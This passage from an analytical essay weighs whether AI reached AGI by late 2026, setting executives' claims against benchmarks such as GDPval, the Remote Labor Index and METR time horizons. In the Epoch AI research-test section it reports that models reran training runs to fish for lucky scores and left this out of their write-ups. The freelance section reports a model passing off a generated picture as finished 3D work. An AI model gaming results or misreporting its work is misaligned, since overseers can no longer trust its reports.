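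Altman had also used the word "spiritual", but he applied it to his own statement in order to take it back. He still treated AGI as a real thing that OpenAI had yet to build and that required more breakthroughs. Brockman applied the word to AGI itself and withdrew nothing. If AGI is a spiritual concept, no test result could show that he was wrong to say "we're there". Altman's correction was more useful because it at least implied that something was missing.

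"Mission concept" is easier to defend, because the term "AGI" can still guide the company after being removed from the contract. But the Charter definition describes what systems can do in the economy, and it remained just as factual after it lost its legal force.

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, took Brockman's answer as an admission that AGI had become "a marketing term". Since nobody had ever agreed on a definition, he wrote, OpenAI lost nothing by using the word to its advantage. But he thought the company had been flippant, because it was largely responsible for how loaded the term had become, partly through the AGI clause, and every headline would now suggest that the world was about to change overnight. He expected people to be disappointed when it didn't, which would make the public more hostile to AI. He thought the use of earlier models to supervise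 Astra's training could be far more important than any declaration, since it was a step toward AI that improves itself.

Siegler is right that a claim nobody can test works well as advertising. His explanation is less convincing for Brockman's interview with Stratechery, in which he discussed at some length what a system would have to do to count as AGI. A person can sincerely believe a product is AGI and also know that saying so will help sell it.

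Gizmodo was also suspicious. It recalled that Altman had dismissed AGI as "not a super useful term" and suggested that he did so when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress. But he was saying this by August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and had its own advance to promote.

### Nadella's remarks in November

Nadella told reporters in November that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. He used the term more narrowly, according to The Verge's report, which Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) excerpted at length. He said he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level," he was asking how a political economy should organize itself around AGI. He did not say that AGI had arrived, so the remark does not show that he had come to agree with Altman.

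At a roundtable after Nadella's keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference, a reporter asked him about new office products from the rival AI lab Anthropic. Nadella replied that people were wrong to see this as a contest between technology firms. He said a sufficiently capable model could become a healthcare company or a financial company, or "take over the government". If one model learned from everything it processed, the knowledge of a firm's employees might end up inside the model, and he wondered what the firm would then be for. In the extreme case, he said, only one firm would be left, and everyone else would be "some affiliate of Anthropic".

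Nadella had already given Patel a version of this warning in February 2025. In November he said that nobody could win an election in an economy with "only capital" and "no labor". In 2025 he had used the growth test mainly to play down claims about AGI, but now he gave the possibility more weight and described how the economy might fail if AGI came and one company controlled it.

The argument also suited Microsoft, which sells office software and would suffer if customers bought everything from a single model developer. The danger may still be real, but Microsoft's interest helps explain why he used Anthropic as his example.

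On 6 December, Satya Nadella published an essay on LinkedIn, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described current models as already capable enough for much everyday office work. He argued that companies should therefore ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" and send easy work to cheaper models. His emphasis was very different from when he told Forbes that AGI was nowhere close, but the two positions are compatible, because a model can be good enough for many office tasks while a person still decides which tasks to give it and answers for the results.

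### The argument about money after April

In February, Branscombe had charged that Altman stood to gain from believing AGI had arrived, because its arrival would free OpenAI from Microsoft. The amendment removed that reward, but Altman and Brockman made their boldest statements in the months that followed, which suggests the reward was not the main reason for such talk.

The contract might have had the opposite effect and kept executives cautious, since a claim of AGI could alarm Microsoft or end up in a legal dispute. This explanation fits Brockman, who made a claim in September that he had not made in the spring, but it fits Altman less well. He said "we built AGIs" in December 2025 and made the Forbes remark weeks later, while the AGI clause was still in force. In August, when the clause no longer restrained him, he said that AGI was still some months off.

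Astra is the simpler explanation for Brockman's change, because it was a much stronger model and he named what impressed him about it. But the amendment and Astra both came between his earlier and later statements, so the dates can't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI still had good financial reasons to want investors and customers to believe that its new model was historic. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation above $1 trillion, according to Gizmodo. It had also fallen behind Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," Altman told TIME.

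Nadella's incentives also changed in April, when Microsoft no longer stood to lose anything under the contract if OpenAI declared AGI. That might explain why his tone had softened by November, but as with Brockman, better models could explain it just as well.

A wish for publicity does less to explain why OpenAI made no formal declaration of AGI. By September the contract gave OpenAI no reason to avoid one, and a declaration would have attracted even more attention than Brockman's opinion did. OpenAI may have worried that future shareholders could hold a formal claim against it. A declaration would also have prompted people to check Astra against the Charter definition. TechRepublic pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark for economically valuable work, out of the launch materials.

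## How far the models met each definition in February and December 2026

GDPval is OpenAI's closest test of the Charter's condition on economically valuable work. OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. For each occupation, experts wrote 30 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment or compiling an insurance report from two investigators' notes. A typical task took a professional about seven hours. Experts then compared the model's work with the professional's and picked the better one or called a tie.

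### Valuable work in February

Ten days after Forbes published the profile, Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* Experts preferred the work of GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's best model on GDPval, to a professional's on 60 percent of tasks and called a tie on another 14 percent, for a combined score of 74 percent.

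This is the best evidence for a literal reading of Altman's remark. The Charter definition uses the word "outperform", so ties should not count, but even without them the model won 60 percent of the tasks, which is a majority. But a task is much less than a job. The experts who wrote the tasks had already worked out what needed doing, written clear instructions and attached the necessary files. The model had one attempt and could not ask a client questions or have a colleague correct it. It also lost outright on about a quarter of the tasks, and an employer would have to check all of its work to find those. Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores would mean people delegating more of their work to AI, not AI taking over whole digital professions. GDPval also leaves out jobs that are mainly physical.

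The Remote Labor Index gave a far lower estimate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it because, according to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025), nobody knew how well progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning translated into automation. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular list of instruments. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good.

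The best model in February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on about 4 percent of these projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 managed 2.5 percent.

The main difference between the two benchmarks is the kind of work they test. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are usually documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index leans toward video, design, audio and 3D models, which require an agent to operate specialized software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. The scoring rules do not explain the gap between 74 percent and 4 percent, since human judges score both benchmarks and both figures count ties as successes.

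The freelance projects are also longer, averaging 29 hours, but length seems to matter less than one would expect. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety found that later models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models failed to transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

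A one-hour limit per project and a shortage of relevant software also lowered the agents' early scores on the Remote Labor Index. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4 percent after the organizers extended the time limit and installed more programs, so these changes alone would not have closed the gap.

Results on APEX-Agents, the third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, suggest that office work was also harder for the models than GDPval results implied. The tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs among files that include material from unrelated projects. Opus 4.6 scored 30 percent. The comparison with GDPval is rough, because APEX-Agents' designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI and used an AI grader, but searching through disorderly files is a normal part of office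 work.

Altman may have been thinking of unreleased models, which these scores don't cover. For public models, GDPval supports the claim that AI could beat professionals on many well-specified desk tasks, but not the claim that it could do most jobs.

### Valuable work after February

In July, the Center for AI Safety published new results for the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of the projects to a client's standard, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported an early figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

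The best score had almost quadrupled since February, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the models, because the organizers changed the agents' setup at the same time. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. Some failures were hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An automated judge that the organizers tested gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did, partly because catching such a fake requires inspecting the project file.

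OpenAI released Astra after these results but, as TechRepublic noted, did not include a GDPval score in the launch. February's 74 percent was therefore not updated, although GDPval is the test most relevant to Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived. Astra did make large gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on other tests of office work. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, compared with Sol's 18.1 percent. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

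Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar situations. Forlini reported that it scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own set-up and 66 percent with the standard one, both above the average human tester's 48 percent. These scores are good evidence of general problem-solving ability, which matters for some definitions of AGI, but weak evidence about whether Astra can do an accountant's job.

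Epoch AI tested models more directly on its own staff's work. In February one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task he set. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65 percent on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, when graded by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard for an employee. One research group's tasks don't represent the whole economy, but as with the freelance projects, the models improved quickly and still fell short of finished professional work.

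### Autonomy

The Charter sets no measure of autonomy. The best available substitute is the time horizon, a measure of AI progress used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can run unattended.

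When Altman spoke to Forbes, the longest time horizon was roughly five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two days after the profile, reached about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish between the strongest models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take.

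METR then assembled harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models including Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 2.8 times in the ten months from February to December, a rise of about sevenfold.

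A sevenfold rise gives 35 hours from a starting point of five, which is close to a work week, but 84 hours from a starting point of 12, which is much too high. Both comparisons are approximate because the tasks changed and the error bars are wide. Still, models in December could clearly handle much longer software projects than those Altman had in February.

Whether this amounts to high autonomy depends on the work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The task lengths are also based on how long people new to the project take, and they work more slowly than an experienced employee. An agent that fails half the time also needs someone to catch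 its failures.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best evaluation designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, but METR had too few judgment tasks to establish a trend.

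Data from inside the AI companies also suggest that time horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compared the companies' figures on their own staff's work with extrapolations from METR's chart. At a stricter threshold of success on 80 percent of tasks, the time horizon for real work was an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, as Faisal reported. The extrapolation for OpenAI was 33 times longer, or almost nine hours. Naam's title is unfair to METR, which had said that its tasks were cleaner than real work, but his comparison is a good reason not to treat a work week as the amount of work a company can give a model without supervision.

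Early testers at Latent.Space, a publication for AI engineers, were more impressed by Astra. They gave it every practical task they could think of and judged it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". They found it could deploy and debug whole systems and direct other agents. They also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered Astra the automated research intern the company had wanted by September.

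#### Epoch AI's research test

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested models without the supervision an intern would have. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

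By a generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. The misleading reports count against the models' autonomy as much as the weak results do, because a manager who has to check every claim has not fully delegated the work.

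Astra did better in a later trial but still did not match the original result, even though it already had information about the human method and based its answer on part of it. This was a single research problem, and the models might have done better on others. But the test shows that the models of autumn 2026 were some way from the fully autonomous researcher that is OpenAI's goal for March 2028.

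### Famous proofs and the "most work" condition

That October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, AI was also used to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. AI had now arguably reached a superhuman level in mathematics, which Chen and colleagues did not require for AGI.

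However, the Charter definition depends on how many kinds of work a system can do, and mathematics is a very small part of the economy. Proving another famous conjecture doesn't increase that number. The proofs would be strong indirect evidence that a system met the definition if mathematical ability carried over to everything else, as it often does in people.

There is good reason to doubt that it carries over so neatly in AI. A mathematical problem comes fully stated, and software can often check a proof line by line, so developers can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, where this kind of training works best, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way. Astra's lead did not extend even from one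 of these two fields to the other. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The proofs show that these models can do more than repeat what people already know. They also make it more plausible that AI will help solve its own remaining problems, which would bring Altman's "medium-sized breakthroughs" sooner.

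### The growth test

Nadella's test of 10 percent growth is much easier to apply. The US economy grew by about 2 percent in 2025, close to its usual rate, and did not come near 10 percent in 2026. It has not grown that fast in any year since the Second World War.

An economy growing by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. One growing by 10 percent doubles in about seven, and after 35 years it would be 28 times its original size.

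AI had not spread far enough to have an effect on that scale. A quarter of US businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. A firm can also use AI without changing much. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

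One objection is that growth lags behind capability, by decades on Nadella's own estimate, so low growth in 2026 is almost no evidence about AGI. The lag might be shorter for AGI than for earlier inventions such as the electric motor, because businesses would need to reorganize less around a system that could do a whole job. But even a fast transition would probably take more than ten months.

Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for why AI's economic effects trail its test scores. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. If so, part of the apparent lag is due to a lack of ability that shows up in the growth test but not in the benchmarks.

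Nadella could also reply that he was asking about effects. He wanted to know when AI would change the economy enough to justify comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, and any delay before that change is part of the answer. AI had not met his standard in either February or December, but because the test measures economic effects, that result alone can't show whether Altman was wrong about what the models could do.

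| Definition | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met. GPT-5.2 Pro beat professionals on 60 percent of GDPval's desk tasks, but the best model completed only about 4 percent of freelance projects. | Not shown. The best published rate on freelance projects was 15.8 percent, from July, and OpenAI launched Astra without a GDPval score. |
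| Charter definition: highly autonomous | Not met. The longest time horizon was about 5 hours on software tasks, or about 12 after Opus 4.6 came out. | Met in part for software, where models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Not met for open-ended research or work that needs judgment. |
| Growth test: growth of around 10 percent a year | Not met. US growth was about 2 percent in the latest full year. | Not met. Growth was still far below 10 percent, and a quarter of US businesses used AI. |
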